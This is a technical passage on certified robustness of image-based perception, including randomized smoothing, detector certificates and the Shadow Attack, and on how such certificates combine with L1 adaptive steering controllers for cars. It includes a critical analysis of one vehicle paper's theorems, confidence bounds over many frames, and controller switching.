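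They certify that the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 and that the box it predicts is accurate, meaning that its overlap with the true box is more than half of the volume the two cover together. Two boxes of equal size are exactly at that limit when one is displaced by a third of its length. To certify accuracy, the method finds an interval for each coordinate of the predicted box, then computes the smallest possible overlap and the largest possible combined volume.

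All the detectors were perfect on unaltered scenes. These are the shares of 62 simulated scenes that Huang and colleagues certified for the full ranges:

| Detector | Sensors | Car reported, ±30° | Box accurate, ±30° | Car reported, 10–15 m | Box accurate, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
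| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, under rotation the method certifies confident detection in all the scenes and accurate boxes in 53.23% of them. The first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs, so no single detector achieves both. The zeros also have different causes. FocalsConv is fragile, since an actual attack left it with no accurate boxes at ±15°. SECOND's zero comes from a loose bound, since 54.8% of its boxes stayed accurate under attack at ±30°. The published results also contain at least one error, because the certified detection rate of a fifth detector, MVX-Net, at ±30° is higher than the rate measured under attack, which it should bound from below.

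The CLOCs results are still reasonable evidence for combining sensors, since it was the only detector with any certified boxes over the full ranges. The tests used small simulated images, 64 by 87 pixels, and assumed an attacker who changes the scene that both sensors observe. They don't cover an attacker who takes control of one sensor.

### Valid certificates on altered images

An attacker who isn't bound by the norm budget can obtain a certificate for the wrong label. The Shadow Attack, designed by Ghiasi and colleagues, adds a smooth perturbation that changes all three colour channels about equally and keeps the average colour shift small. It resembles soft shading, which people hardly notice even though its norm is large. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack optimises the perturbation towards the wrong label over 400 noisy copies of the picture, so that the altered picture ends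 up well inside the wrong class. In one example, the classifier labels a black swan as a hook and certifies that label with a large radius.

The certificate is still valid because it guarantees only that the label is stable. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for altered pictures and 0.47 for natural ones, so a large radius did not indicate that a picture was unaltered. The effect was weaker on ImageNet, where the average radius with the same noise was 0.38 for altered pictures and 0.61 for natural ones, though the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels. Networks certified with interval bounds were also vulnerable. Across eight large CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, an average of 33% of altered pictures received a certificate for a wrong label, while 29% of natural pictures received one for the right label.

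Certificates can also help an attacker find smaller perturbations. No change to the image smaller than the certified radius can alter the label, so the attacker can leave those changes out of the search. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues report that an attack using this information found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

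### Does a certificate make the system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness may at present provide more "security theater" than security, because an attacker needs to find only one attack that the certificate doesn't cover, such as using a different norm or rotating the picture. They add that a radius means little without context, since a distance of 2 from a picture may include all the others in one data set and none in another. In their view, the only reliable information for a user is that a prediction has no certificate.

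The paper accepts the objection that partial protection is still protection, but argues that overconfidence is likely to undo the benefit. It supports this claim about how people behave by analogy with data privacy, not with evidence about users of certified models.

A better answer to the technical part of the criticism is that engineers can check a stated threat model and widen it. They can measure how large a sticker appears to the camera, whereas an untested assumption about "small" perturbations gives them little to check. Xiang and colleagues widened their threat model from a square patch to any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture. They needed only six mask shapes, and the proof that these cover every such rectangle is simple arithmetic. For example, a rectangle between 13 and 23 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide, so a mask 23 pixels high and 38 pixels wide covers it.

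Guarding against a wider range of patches lowers certified accuracy and requires more checks. On 500 ImageNet pictures, allowing any rectangle lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of the same total area. To certify a picture against two patches, the network has to be right under every choice of four masks instead of two. With 36 masks, that means 58,905 combinations of different masks instead of 630, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover a third patch.

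## A steering controller that tolerates a range of road friction

Whichever method certifies the network, the controller receives a range of values for the cornering stiffness C and must keep the car in its lane for every value in that range. Designing such a controller requires a model of how C affects the car's motion.

### The bicycle model

The usual model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, which turns the car into a bicycle that can't lean. Rajamani (2012), in *Lateral Vehicle Dynamics*, derives it in three steps:

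1. Find the slip angles. Suppose the car moves forward at speed V, drifts sideways at speed v and turns at rate r. The front tyres then move sideways at v + ℓf r and the rear tyres at v − ℓr r, where ℓf and ℓr are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. For small angles, the front slip angle is u − (v + ℓf r)/V, where u is the steering angle, and the rear slip angle is −(v − ℓr r)/V.
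2. Multiply each slip angle by 2C to get the sideways force on that axle, since each axle has two tyres.
3. Apply Newton's laws. The sum of the two forces accelerates the car sideways, and the difference between their turning moments rotates it.

Suppose a 1,600 kg car is driving straight ahead and steers by 0.01 radians. With C = 80,000 newtons per radian, the front axle initially produces 1,600 newtons and the car accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared. With C = 30,000, it produces 600 newtons and the acceleration is 0.375 metres per second squared.

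A lane-keeping controller needs the same equations in terms of the distance e from the lane centre and the heading error ψ. On a straight road, with the same C for all tyres, they are

ë = −(4C/mV) ė + (4C/m) ψ − (2C(ℓf − ℓr)/mV) ψ̇ + (2C/m) u

ψ̈ = −(2C(ℓf − ℓr)/IV) ė + (2C(ℓf − ℓr)/I) ψ − (2C(ℓf² + ℓr²)/IV) ψ̇ + (2Cℓf/I) u.

Here m is the car's mass, I is its resistance to turning (the yaw moment of inertia), and each dot means a rate of change. C multiplies every term on the right-hand side, and the terms that contain a velocity are also divided by V. Yang and colleagues write the equations as ṡ = As + bu, where the state s contains e, ė, ψ and ψ̇. Their matrices agree with Rajamani's derivation. A bend in the road adds another term.

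The model assumes a constant speed, small angles and a sideways force that keeps growing with the slip angle, whereas the force from a real tyre reaches a maximum. If the friction coefficient on snow is 0.2, the road can push this car sideways with at most about 3,100 newtons. With C = 30,000, the four tyres in the model reach that force at a slip angle of only 1.5°, and at larger angles the model predicts more force than the road can supply. Rajamani notes that at large slip angles the force also depends on the load on the tyre and on how hard the car is braking or accelerating.

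### Why low stiffness limits speed

Without steering corrections, a car doesn't return to the lane centre, whatever its speed. If it is half a metre off-centre and parallel to the lane, it stays there. If its heading is off by 0.01 radians at 20 metres per second, it drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second until it leaves the lane.

A rear-heavy car can also spin. When such a car drifts sideways, the front and rear tyres push back equally hard, but the front tyres are further from the centre of gravity. Their push therefore turns the nose away from the direction of the drift, which increases the slip. The tyres also resist the turning itself, but this resistance is inversely proportional to speed, so above a critical speed it is too weak. The car is stable without steering corrections only if

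V² < 2CL²/(m(ℓf − ℓr)),

where L = ℓf + ℓr is the wheelbase (here L is not a Lipschitz constant). The condition comes from the two-by-two matrix that governs v and r. Its determinant has to be positive, which requires 4C²L²/(mIV²) to exceed 2C(ℓf − ℓr)/I.

If m = 1,600 kg, ℓf = 1.5 metres and ℓr = 1.2 metres, then L is 2.7 metres. The critical speed is about 49 metres per second at C = 80,000, about 30 at C = 30,000, and about 25 at C = 20,000, the bottom of the range for snow.

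Some cars have no critical speed. *On the Handling Dynamics of Automated Vehicles* (Orosz, Vörös and Takács, 2026) uses a 2,000 kg car whose centre of gravity lies exactly halfway between the axles. For this car, the right-hand side of the condition is infinite, so the model gives no limit. It also gives none for nose-heavy cars.

A controller can also keep a car stable above its critical speed, if its corrections have the right strength. Orosz and colleagues simulate a steering law that turns the wheels by 0.01 radians for each metre of sideways error and 0.8 radians for each radian of heading error. At 15 metres per second, the car completes a 3.5-metre lane change without overshooting, and the steering angle never exceeds about 2°. The simulation assumes that the wheels roll without slipping, so its results don't depend on friction. With real tyres, the same steering angle produces only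 three eighths as much force at C = 30,000 as at 80,000. The designer can choose fixed gains that are acceptable over the whole range, or let the controller adjust them as the car drives.

### L1 adaptive control, part by part

Controllers that adjust themselves date from the 1950s, when engineers wanted autopilots for aircraft that flew over a wide range of speeds and altitudes. Engineers flight-tested early designs with very little analysis, and one of the rocket-powered X-15 aircraft was lost. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) describes a method designed so that engineers can calculate its limits before the first flight. Hovakimyan also co-wrote the vehicle paper, which uses this four-part method.

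**The nominal model.** The designer picks one value Ĉ from the stiffness range and chooses fixed steering gains k_m for a car with exactly that stiffness. The steering angle is −k_m s plus an adaptive correction u_a. The model of the real car is then

ṡ = A_m s + b_m(w u_a + θᵀs + d).

A_m describes the nominal car with its fixed gains, for which every deviation dies out, and b_m describes how steering affects it. The unknowns are w, θ and d. The gain w is C/Ĉ, so if the true stiffness C is 20,000 and the assumed value Ĉ is 30,000, steering has two thirds of the expected effect. The vector θ collects the errors that depend on the state, and d collects outside influences such as wind.

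This equation assumes that every error acts on the car the way steering does, but errors in the rear tyre forces don't. Suppose the rear tyres produce 500 newtons less force than the nominal model predicts. Extra steering can supply the missing 500 newtons, but at the front axle, 2.7 metres away, so it leaves an unwanted turning moment of 1,350 newton-metres. Yang and colleagues state that their system meets the theory's assumptions and don't discuss this error. As written, the theory's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their car.

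The **state predictor** simulates the same equation with the controller's current estimates of w, θ and d. The difference between the predicted and the measured state shows how wrong the estimates are. This requires measuring all four components of the state, and the vehicle paper assumes that an attacker can't alter those measurements.

**The adaptation law.** The estimates change in whichever direction reduces the prediction error, at a rate set by the adaptation gain Γ. In a system with a single state x, the estimate of θ changes at a rate of −Γ × x × (predicted x − measured x). With Γ = 10,000, a measured x of 0.50 and a predicted x of 0.52, it falls by 0.1 within a millisecond. With four states, a matrix P weights the errors. It solves A_mᵀP + PA_m = −Q, where Q is any symmetric positive definite matrix. (The vehicle paper prints the transpose on the other A_m, which is wrong for this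 purpose.)

A step called projection keeps the estimates within known bounds. For a range of 20,000 to 40,000 with Ĉ = 30,000, the true w lies between 0.67 and 1.33, so projection stops an estimate of w at the edge of that interval. The estimates may still not converge to the true values, so the car can't rely on them to check the camera's information about the road.

Standard adaptive controllers apply the whole correction at once, so a high Γ makes the steering oscillate rapidly and leaves little tolerance for delay. For a one-state system with an unknown constant push, the formulas in Hovakimyan and colleagues give a tolerable delay of about 1/Γ seconds, or a tenth of a millisecond at Γ = 10,000. L1 control passes the correction through a low-pass filter, which removes its fast changes. The tolerable delay is then about π/2 divided by the filter's bandwidth, however large Γ is. A bandwidth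 of 10 radians per second allows a delay of about 0.16 seconds.

### The norm condition

The filter also leaves some of the error uncorrected, and the car could still become unstable as a result. The theory rules this out if

‖G‖₁ · max‖θ‖₁ < 1.

Here G = H(1 − F), where H describes how the nominal car responds to an input and F is the filter. The term 1 − F gives the part of the correction that the filter removes. ‖G‖₁ is the L1 norm that gives the method its name. For a single output, it is the integral of the absolute value of G's response to a brief pulse. This equals the highest peak in the output that an input of size at most 1 can cause. With several outputs, ‖G‖₁ is the largest of their norms. The second factor, max‖θ‖₁, is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of θ's entries.

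The product limits how much of a deviation feeds back. If the product is 0.5, a deviation of 1 metre can cause at most another 0.5 metres, which can cause at most another 0.25, and so on, for a total of at most 2 metres.

Consider the system ẋ = −x + u + θx, where x is a distance in metres and θ is an unknown constant between −5 and 5. If θ is 5 and nobody corrects it, x doubles every 0.17 seconds. The table shows what the condition guarantees for a starting deviation of 0.5 metres:

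| Filter bandwidth (radians per second) | ‖G‖₁ | Product with θ = 5 | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.268 | 1.34 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.77 | 2.2 metres |
| 20 | 0.085 | 0.43 | 0.9 metres |

The condition is stricter than necessary. For a constant θ of 5, the system is stable at any bandwidth above 4, but the condition holds only for bandwidths above about 7.3.

These limits apply to the reference system, which is the same controller with perfect estimates. Hovakimyan and colleagues prove that the real controller stays within a fixed multiple of 1/√Γ of the reference system at all times, including the transient, the period just after a disturbance when the car is furthest off course. In the example with a bandwidth of 10, the gap is at most 4.4 centimetres if Γ is 1,000,000, and 44 centimetres if Γ is 10,000. In practice, computer speed and sensor noise limit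 how large Γ can be.

The proof also needs known limits on how fast θ and d change. A car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice loses most of its stiffness within a fraction of a second, and allowing for such a fast change makes the guaranteed gap larger. The vehicle paper's definition of a robust controller requires the deviation to have a finite bound but doesn't limit the size of that bound. A bound of 3 metres would meet this requirement, even though the car could leave its lane.

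### From a stiffness range to a top speed

An adaptive controller can only react once the car has started to behave differently from the prediction. Yang and colleagues use the camera to prepare for the road ahead. Given the range for C and a nominal value Ĉ inside it, the controller chooses its filter gain k and top speed V by solving

maximise V, subject to ‖G‖₁ ≤ λ for every possible w, and k ≤ k_max.

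Here λ is a constant below 1/max‖θ‖₁, so the first constraint is the norm condition. The filter's bandwidth is w × k. Raising k can make ‖G‖₁ arbitrarily small, but it also reduces the tolerable delay, so k is capped at k_max. The designer must also choose k_m and P so that the nominal car is stable at every speed the solver may return.

The range affects the norm condition in two ways. For the front tyres, every entry of θ is proportional to w − 1, so a stiffness further from Ĉ means a larger θ. A low w also slows the filter. With Ĉ at the midpoint of each range and k = 10, the figures are:

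| Range of C (newtons per radian) | w | Largest relative error in C | Slowest filter (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, 80,000–120,000 | 0.80–1.20 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Light rain, 60,000–80,000 | 0.86–1.14 | 14% | 8.6 |
| Heavy rain, 40,000–60,000 | 0.80–1.20 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Snow, 20,000–40,000 | 0.67–1.33 | 33% | 6.7 |
| All four, 20,000–120,000 | 0.29–1.71 | 71% | 2.9 |

The two effects compound. Suppose that in the one-state example θ can be up to ten times the relative error in C. The product in the norm condition is then 0.72 for snow but 2.8 for the combined range. Raising k to about 40 would satisfy the condition for the combined range, but the tolerable delay would drop to 0.02 seconds where w is highest, compared with 0.12 seconds for snow with k = 10.

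If k is already at its cap, the solver can only change the speed. Slowing down helps because the tyres damp sideways motion at a rate of 4C/(mV). For the 1,600 kg car with C = 30,000, that is 3.75 per second at 20 metres per second and 7.5 at half that speed. But some entries of θ also contain 1/V and grow as the car slows down, so a lower speed doesn't automatically satisfy the condition. For a given Ĉ, widening the range can only tighten the constraints, so it never raises the top speed.

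The solver does not account for how sharp a bend is or how much total force the tyres can produce. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, no controller can take a bend of 100-metre radius faster than about 14 metres per second. The designer has to impose this limit separately, by capping the speed the solver can choose.

Yang and colleagues remark that the problem always has a solution, because the car can stop. But the model divides by V, so at V = 0 its equations are undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. Stopping is still a sensible fallback, but it needs a separate justification. At speeds below about 5 metres per second, Rajamani considers it reasonable to use a simpler model that doesn't include C and assumes the wheels travel exactly where they point. A designer could switch to that model as the car slows down. The braking would also need analysis, because the steering model assumes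 constant speed and a braking tyre has less force left for steering.

### Does the adaptation add anything?

Control researchers disagree about the value of L1 control. In *L1-Adaptive Control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) analysed a simple system whose state the controller can measure, and concluded that adding the filter to a standard adaptive controller worsens its performance and robust stability. *What is L1 adaptive control* objects that adaptive controllers used filters long before L1 control. It also calls some comparisons in favour of the method misleading, because they don't show what causes the improvement.

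A further criticism is that an L1 controller is nearly a fixed linear controller, and the method's own developers supply the algebra for it. Hovakimyan and colleagues show that the reference controller can be rewritten so that it contains none of the unknown quantities. In the one-state example with a bandwidth of 10, it becomes

u = −10x − 10∫x dt.

This is a proportional-integral controller, a standard design in industry, with two constant gains. The real controller approaches it as Γ grows. An engineer who follows the theory will choose a large Γ and so get a controller that behaves much like one that doesn't adapt.

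The developers dispute the critics' analysis. In *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, they say the method's main contribution is to separate estimation from control, so that adaptation can be arbitrarily fast while the tolerable delay stays above a fixed minimum. They also make use of the link with linear control. In *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan find better ways to choose the filter by starting from the equivalence between the reference controller and a disturbance observer, a linear design that estimates disturbances and subtracts them.

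Gregory and Valavani report flight tests on a small unmanned aircraft, based on the Rohrs counterexample, a problem from the early 1980s that exposed the weaknesses of the adaptive controllers of the time. The aircraft stayed stable and behaved predictably even with artificially added dynamics that the controller's model left out. This is good evidence that the method works on real hardware, but the tests don't show whether a fixed linear controller would have done as well.

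The dispute has limited consequences for the car, because the vehicle paper's overall argument works with any controller whose guarantee holds for the whole stiffness range. A designer who accepts the criticism could compute one fixed controller for each label and switch between them. Engineers already certify the flight controls of commercial aircraft in a similar way, by checking the stability margins of a separate set of gains at each operating point.

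## Joining the certificate to the controller

Two statements are enough to join a certificate to a robust controller:

- For every perturbation within the budget, the set that the controller receives contains the true stiffness.
- The controller's guarantee holds for every stiffness in the set it receives.

If both are true, the guarantee holds for the whole car under every perturbation within the budget, because no such perturbation can leave the controller unable to handle the road it is on. This rule works with any kind of certificate and controller. The car gets the same guarantee as the controller, so if the controller guarantees only that the deviation from the lane centre is finite, nothing stronger is guaranteed for the car.

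Most of the difficulty lies in connecting the rule, which is about the true stiffness, to a certificate, which is about the prediction.

### The theorems in the vehicle paper

Yang and colleagues call a control algorithm robust if it returns a robust controller whenever the set it receives contains the true parameters. They adapt the smoothing theorem to safe label sets. Let a be the smoothed classifier's label for the clean image, S(a) the safe label set for a, and b the most likely label outside S(a). Their Proposition 1 states that the label stays in S(a) for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most

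R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pa) − Φ⁻¹(pb)).

In ordinary smoothing, b would be the runner-up among all the labels. Here it is the most likely unsafe one.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the votes on a picture of light rain are 70% for "light rain", 25% for "heavy rain", 4% for "sunny" and 1% for "snow". An ordinary certificate has to rule out a change to "heavy rain", so its radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.67) = 0.30. But that mistake would only slow the car down, and "sunny" is the only unsafe label. A certificate that only has to rule out "sunny" has a radius of 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.75) = 0.57, which is nearly twice as large.

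The vehicle paper uses the most common label, but using the order of the labels would allow a still larger radius. If the program sorts the votes from "snow" to "sunny" and returns the median label, the attacker has to raise "sunny" from 4% to 50% of the votes. That takes a perturbation of at least 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.88. The proof for median smoothing applies here, and Chiang and colleagues already treat an object's label as one more number to smooth.

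Three theorems then connect the prediction to the controller:

- Theorem IV.1 covers classifiers. If the stiffness range for the clean image's label contains the true stiffness, the controller designed from the perturbed image's label is robust for every perturbation up to R.
- Theorem IV.2 covers regressors. Let m be the median output for the clean image, and let q₁ and q₂ be the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles. If m is within β of the true stiffness, a controller that receives the interval from min(q₁, m − β) to max(q₂, m + β) is robust for every perturbation up to ε.
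- Theorem V.1 covers the L1 controller. It states that within the certified radius, the range for the perturbed image's label includes both the true stiffness and the nominal value Ĉ, so L1 theory supplies the finite bounds that the definition of robustness requires.

For these theorems to protect a car on the road, six conditions have to hold:

1. The controller's set contains the true stiffness whichever safe label the attacker produces.
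2. The car can compute the set from the image it receives.
3. The perturbation stays within a budget that the designer fixed in advance.
4. The prediction for the clean image is as accurate as the designer assumed.
5. The sampled certificates are valid on every frame of the drive.
6. The car stays stable when the controller's settings change from frame to frame.

This list comes from an independent analysis of the theorems, not from the paper. The same is true of any argument or calculation below given without a source.

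### A safe label can exclude the true stiffness

Suppose an attacker makes the classifier return "snow" on a sunny road with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per radian. Proposition 1 allows this, but the controller receives a range of 20,000 to 40,000, which excludes the true value. Theorem V.1 is false in this case, and Theorem IV.1 doesn't follow from the definition of a robust algorithm, which covers only sets that contain the true value.

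The car does drive more slowly, but it also steers too strongly. With Ĉ = 30,000, the steering has 3.3 times the effect that the controller assumes, while the design for snow allows for at most 1.33 times. By the rough delay formula for a one-state system with a filter gain of 10, the tolerable delay drops from 0.12 to 0.05 seconds. A steering system with a delay of 0.08 seconds would be stable on snow but might oscillate on the sunny road. The lower speed could prevent this, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

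As it stands, the argument works only while the label stays the same or changes to one with the same range, for example from "asphalt" to "cobblestone". In the light rain example, this restriction reduces the radius to 0.30, which removes the gain from the safe label set.

The repair is to read the safe label sets in reverse. When the classifier returns a label, the controller prepares for every true label for which that one would be safe:

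| Label the car reads | True labels to allow for | Range of C (newtons per radian) | Largest relative error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Sunny | 80,000–120,000 | 20% |
| Light rain | Light rain, sunny | 60,000–120,000 | 33% |
| Heavy rain | Heavy rain, light rain, sunny | 40,000–120,000 | 50% |
| Snow | All four | 20,000–120,000 | 71% |

The errors are calculated assuming that Ĉ is the midpoint of each range. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly, then by Proposition 1 the perturbed label stays in the true label's safe set. The union therefore includes the true label's range, and the controller's guarantee applies.

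This is a serious drawback, because the controller of a car on real snow must now also allow for dry asphalt, even with no attacker nearby. In the one-state example from the discussion of L1 control, the norm condition fails for both "heavy rain" and "snow" at a filter gain of 10, with products of about 1.3 and 2.8. Meeting the condition would require either driving much more slowly or accepting a much smaller tolerable delay.

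Smaller safe label sets reduce the cost. If each set contains only the true label and the next more cautious one, a reading of "snow" leads to a range of 20,000–60,000. The radius in the light rain example is still 0.57 because the most likely unsafe label is still "sunny".

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the same reversal for networks that estimate distances. A perception contract lists the outputs a network may give in each state of the vehicle. Its preimage lists the states that could have led to a given output, and the paper's controller chooses its action for the riskiest of these states.

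### The car receives only the altered image

In an experiment, researchers can compute R and the quantiles from the clean image, but a car under attack has only the altered image.

This is not a problem for an ordinary certificate, because a certificate around the received image also covers the clean one. That symmetry does not hold for safe label sets. No label is unsafe when the road is sunny, so Proposition 1 sets no limit on the radius at an image that the classifier labels "sunny". If an attacker turns "snow" into "sunny" and the car computes the certificate from the received image, the car gets an unlimited radius even though this is the most dangerous mistake the classifier can make.

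The car should instead work out which labels the clean image could have had. For any label with a share p of the votes, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ε/σ between the two images. A label with share p at the received image can therefore have won at the clean image only if

Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p) ≤ 2ε/σ,

where p_top is the winner's share at the received image.

Suppose σ = 0.5, ε = 0.35, and the received image gets 70% of its votes for "snow", 25% for "heavy rain", 4% for "light rain" and 1% for "sunny". The limit is 1.4, and the difference is 1.20 for "heavy rain", 2.28 for "light rain" and 2.85 for "sunny". Only "heavy rain" is below the limit, so the clean image's label was either "snow" or "heavy rain". The controller prepares for 20,000–60,000, compared with 20,000–120,000 under the full reversed sets. This calculation makes safe label sets unnecessary. In practice the program has only a sample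 of votes, so it must use a lower confidence bound for the winner and an upper one for each rival.

The regression theorem has the same problem in a less obvious form. Its interval contains the true stiffness because the theorem assumes it is within β of m. The quantiles only ensure the interval also contains the prediction for the perturbed image, which the L1 controller needs as its nominal value. If the car applies the formula to the received image, the interval may not contain the true stiffness.

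For example, suppose β is 5,000, ε = σ, and the network's outputs under noise are normal with a standard deviation of 4,000. The true stiffness is 25,000 and the median for the clean image is 30,000, so the assumption about β just holds. The attacker can raise the median to 34,000. The quantiles at the received image are 30,000 and 38,000, and the theorem's formula gives an interval of 29,000–39,000, which excludes the true stiffness of 25,000.

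The correct interval follows in two steps:

1. By median smoothing, the clean image's median lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the outputs for the received image. Call these r₁ and r₂.
2. The true stiffness is within β of the clean image's median, so it lies between r₁ − β and r₂ + β.

In the example this gives a range of 25,000–43,000, which contains the true value. The two errors must be added because the attacker can push the estimate further in the direction it was already wrong.

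In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) build their sets this way for a network that estimates a vehicle's state. They use linear relaxation to bound the network's output over every observation within ε of the received one, then widen those bounds by the assumed error on clean observations.

### "Arbitrary" perturbations still need a budget

Theorem IV.2 provides an interval that depends on the perturbation budget ε, so the designer has to choose ε first. Yang and colleagues find it surprising that the theorem holds for an arbitrary ε, and conclude that perturbations of any size can't destabilise the car. But the theorem doesn't provide a single interval that works for every budget.

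With the numbers from the last example and σ = 0.5, the received image gives these intervals:

| Budget ε | Interval for the true stiffness (newtons per radian) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000–43,000 |
| 1.0 | 21,000–47,000 |
| 2.0 | 13,000–55,000 |

A car designed for ε = 0.5 has no guarantee against a perturbation of 1.0. As ε grows, the quantiles approach the smallest and largest outputs that the network can produce, and the camera contributes less. In the limit, the designer could ignore the camera and build one controller for every road from 20,000 to 120,000. That controller would withstand image perturbations of any size because it wouldn't use the image. The camera is useful only if it narrows the range, and how far it can safely do so depends on ε. Yang and colleagues note that a larger ε degrades the car's performance.

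### Errors on clean images

No certificate supplies β. A designer can measure the largest error on a set of test images, but the network may make larger errors on a road surface that the set doesn't include.

The vehicle paper's training data also set a minimum for β. Yang and colleagues had no measured stiffness for their images, so they trained the regressor on the midpoint of each label's range. A regressor that fits these values perfectly returns 100,000 for every sunny picture, though the true value may be anywhere from 80,000 to 120,000. A single β for all roads therefore has to be at least 20,000. In light rain, the interval is then 50,000–90,000 even without an attack, twice as wide as the range for the label "light rain". The classifier avoids this extra width, but it depends on a correct label and an accurate lookup table.

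Conformal prediction replaces the assumed bound with one that fails at a known rate. The designer measures the true stiffness on n roads and sorts the network's errors from smallest to largest. The bound β is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 roads and α = 1%, it is the 990th error. If a new road comes from the same distribution as the others, the error on it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding β. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) combines this idea with randomized smoothing, so that the prediction set keeps its stated coverage when an attacker perturbs the input. Such a set could allow for both natural error and the attack.

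When a car drives on an icy road for the first time, conditions differ from those in the designer's calibration data. For such cases, the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust versions of conformal prediction, but it describes the design of controllers with end-to-end safety guarantees as an open problem.

Miao and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle in different kinds of weather, with no attacker, and picked 45 scenarios in which errors by the camera's networks led to a safety violation. Acting on the riskiest state in a set learned from data prevented the violation in 33 of them and made the drives only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suspect that the learned set didn't contain the true state in the other 12.

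### 108,000 frames an hour

At 30 frames a second, a car processes 108,000 frames an hour, so the usual failure probability of 0.001 per image allows an average of up to 108 invalid smoothing certificates an hour.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related. To keep the failure probability for a whole hour below 0.001, the program can therefore allow each frame a failure probability of 0.001/108,000, or about 0.000000009.

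This makes each frame's failure probability about 100,000 times smaller, but the radius shrinks only a little. In the earlier example with σ = 0.25 and 940 of 1,000 votes for "snow", the lower confidence bound drops to 88.8% and the radius from 0.34 to 0.30. After a unanimous vote, the largest possible radii are:

| Noisy copies per frame | Failure probability 0.001 per frame | Failure probability 0.001 per hour |
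|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The penalty is small because the bound after a unanimous vote is α^(1/n), which depends only on log(α)/n, so taking 2.7 times as many copies restores the original radius. The penalty is also small for median smoothing. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the program uses about the 904th as its upper limit instead of the 877th, which raises the limit from about 34,600 to 35,200 newtons per radian.

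The correction requires new, unpredictable noise for every frame. If the program reuses noise, an attacker who learns it can search for an image on which that sample is misleading, and the failure probability for that frame may be far above 0.001. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that certificates for single inputs are hard to apply when the attacker adapts from one step to the next. Here the attacker may adapt too, but each frame has its own certificate and its own budget. With fresh noise, the failure probability for a frame stays within its limit whatever happened in earlier frames.

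Conformal prediction has no such easy correction. To get a failure probability of α, the designer needs about 1/α measurements, here 108 million roads. The proxy certificates from Zargarbashi and colleagues have a similar limitation, and their 5% target would allow 5,400 false approvals an hour if every frame were under attack.

A better way to set β is to treat each drive as one measurement. The designer records the largest error in each of 99 drives and sets β to the largest of these. A new drive from the same distribution then has at most a 1% chance of containing a frame with an error larger than β.

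### Switching between controllers

The theorems cover one image and one controller, but a moving car's label may change with every frame, and each label has its own steering gains, filter and top speed. The vehicle paper's definition of robustness also requires the car's behaviour to approach that of the reference system as time goes to infinity, but a new frame arrives every thirtieth of a second. Two controllers that would each keep the car stable on their own can make it unstable if it switches between them at the wrong moments.

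A simplified car shows how. Suppose that its distance e from the lane centre obeys

ë = −ke − 0.2ė,

where k is 1 with the gains for "sunny" and 4 with the stronger gains for "snow". With either value, the car swings around the lane centre and settles. Suppose now that the road is sunny and the attacker can produce either label. While the car drifts outwards, the attacker shows "sunny", so the steering corrects gently and the car goes further. When the car turns back, the attacker shows "snow", so it returns faster and crosses the centre at a higher speed. Each swing is about 1.6 times as wide as the one before. A car that first crosses the centre at 0.5 metres per second sideways drifts out by 0.43 metres, then 0.69, 1.09 and 1.74, all within nine seconds. The attacker only has to change the label about once a second, and both labels are in the safe label set for a sunny road.

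One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems*, work this out for L1 controllers. They note that earlier flight applications either used a single set of gains or changed gains without a rigorous stability analysis. They give each controller its own Lyapunov function, an energy that falls at a rate of at least λ while that controller is in use. Because each controller measures energy differently, the value may jump by up to a factor μ at a switch. The system is stable if the time between switches is always at least

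ln μ / ((1 − a)λ),

where a is any number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the decay rate λ that remains after making up for the jumps.

In the example, λ is 0.2 per second and, with suitably scaled functions, μ is about 2. The dwell time therefore has to exceed ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 70 metres in that time. If it drives onto ice just after a switch, it has to keep using a controller designed for a different surface until the dwell time ends.

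Hespanha and Morse prove in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that switching only has to be slow on average. The car can then react at once to real ice, as long as it doesn't switch too often over longer periods. But an attacker can use up the allowed switches by triggering false ones, so the car should keep one in reserve. It can use that switch to move to a controller for the full range of 20,000–120,000, and stay on it until more switches are allowed.

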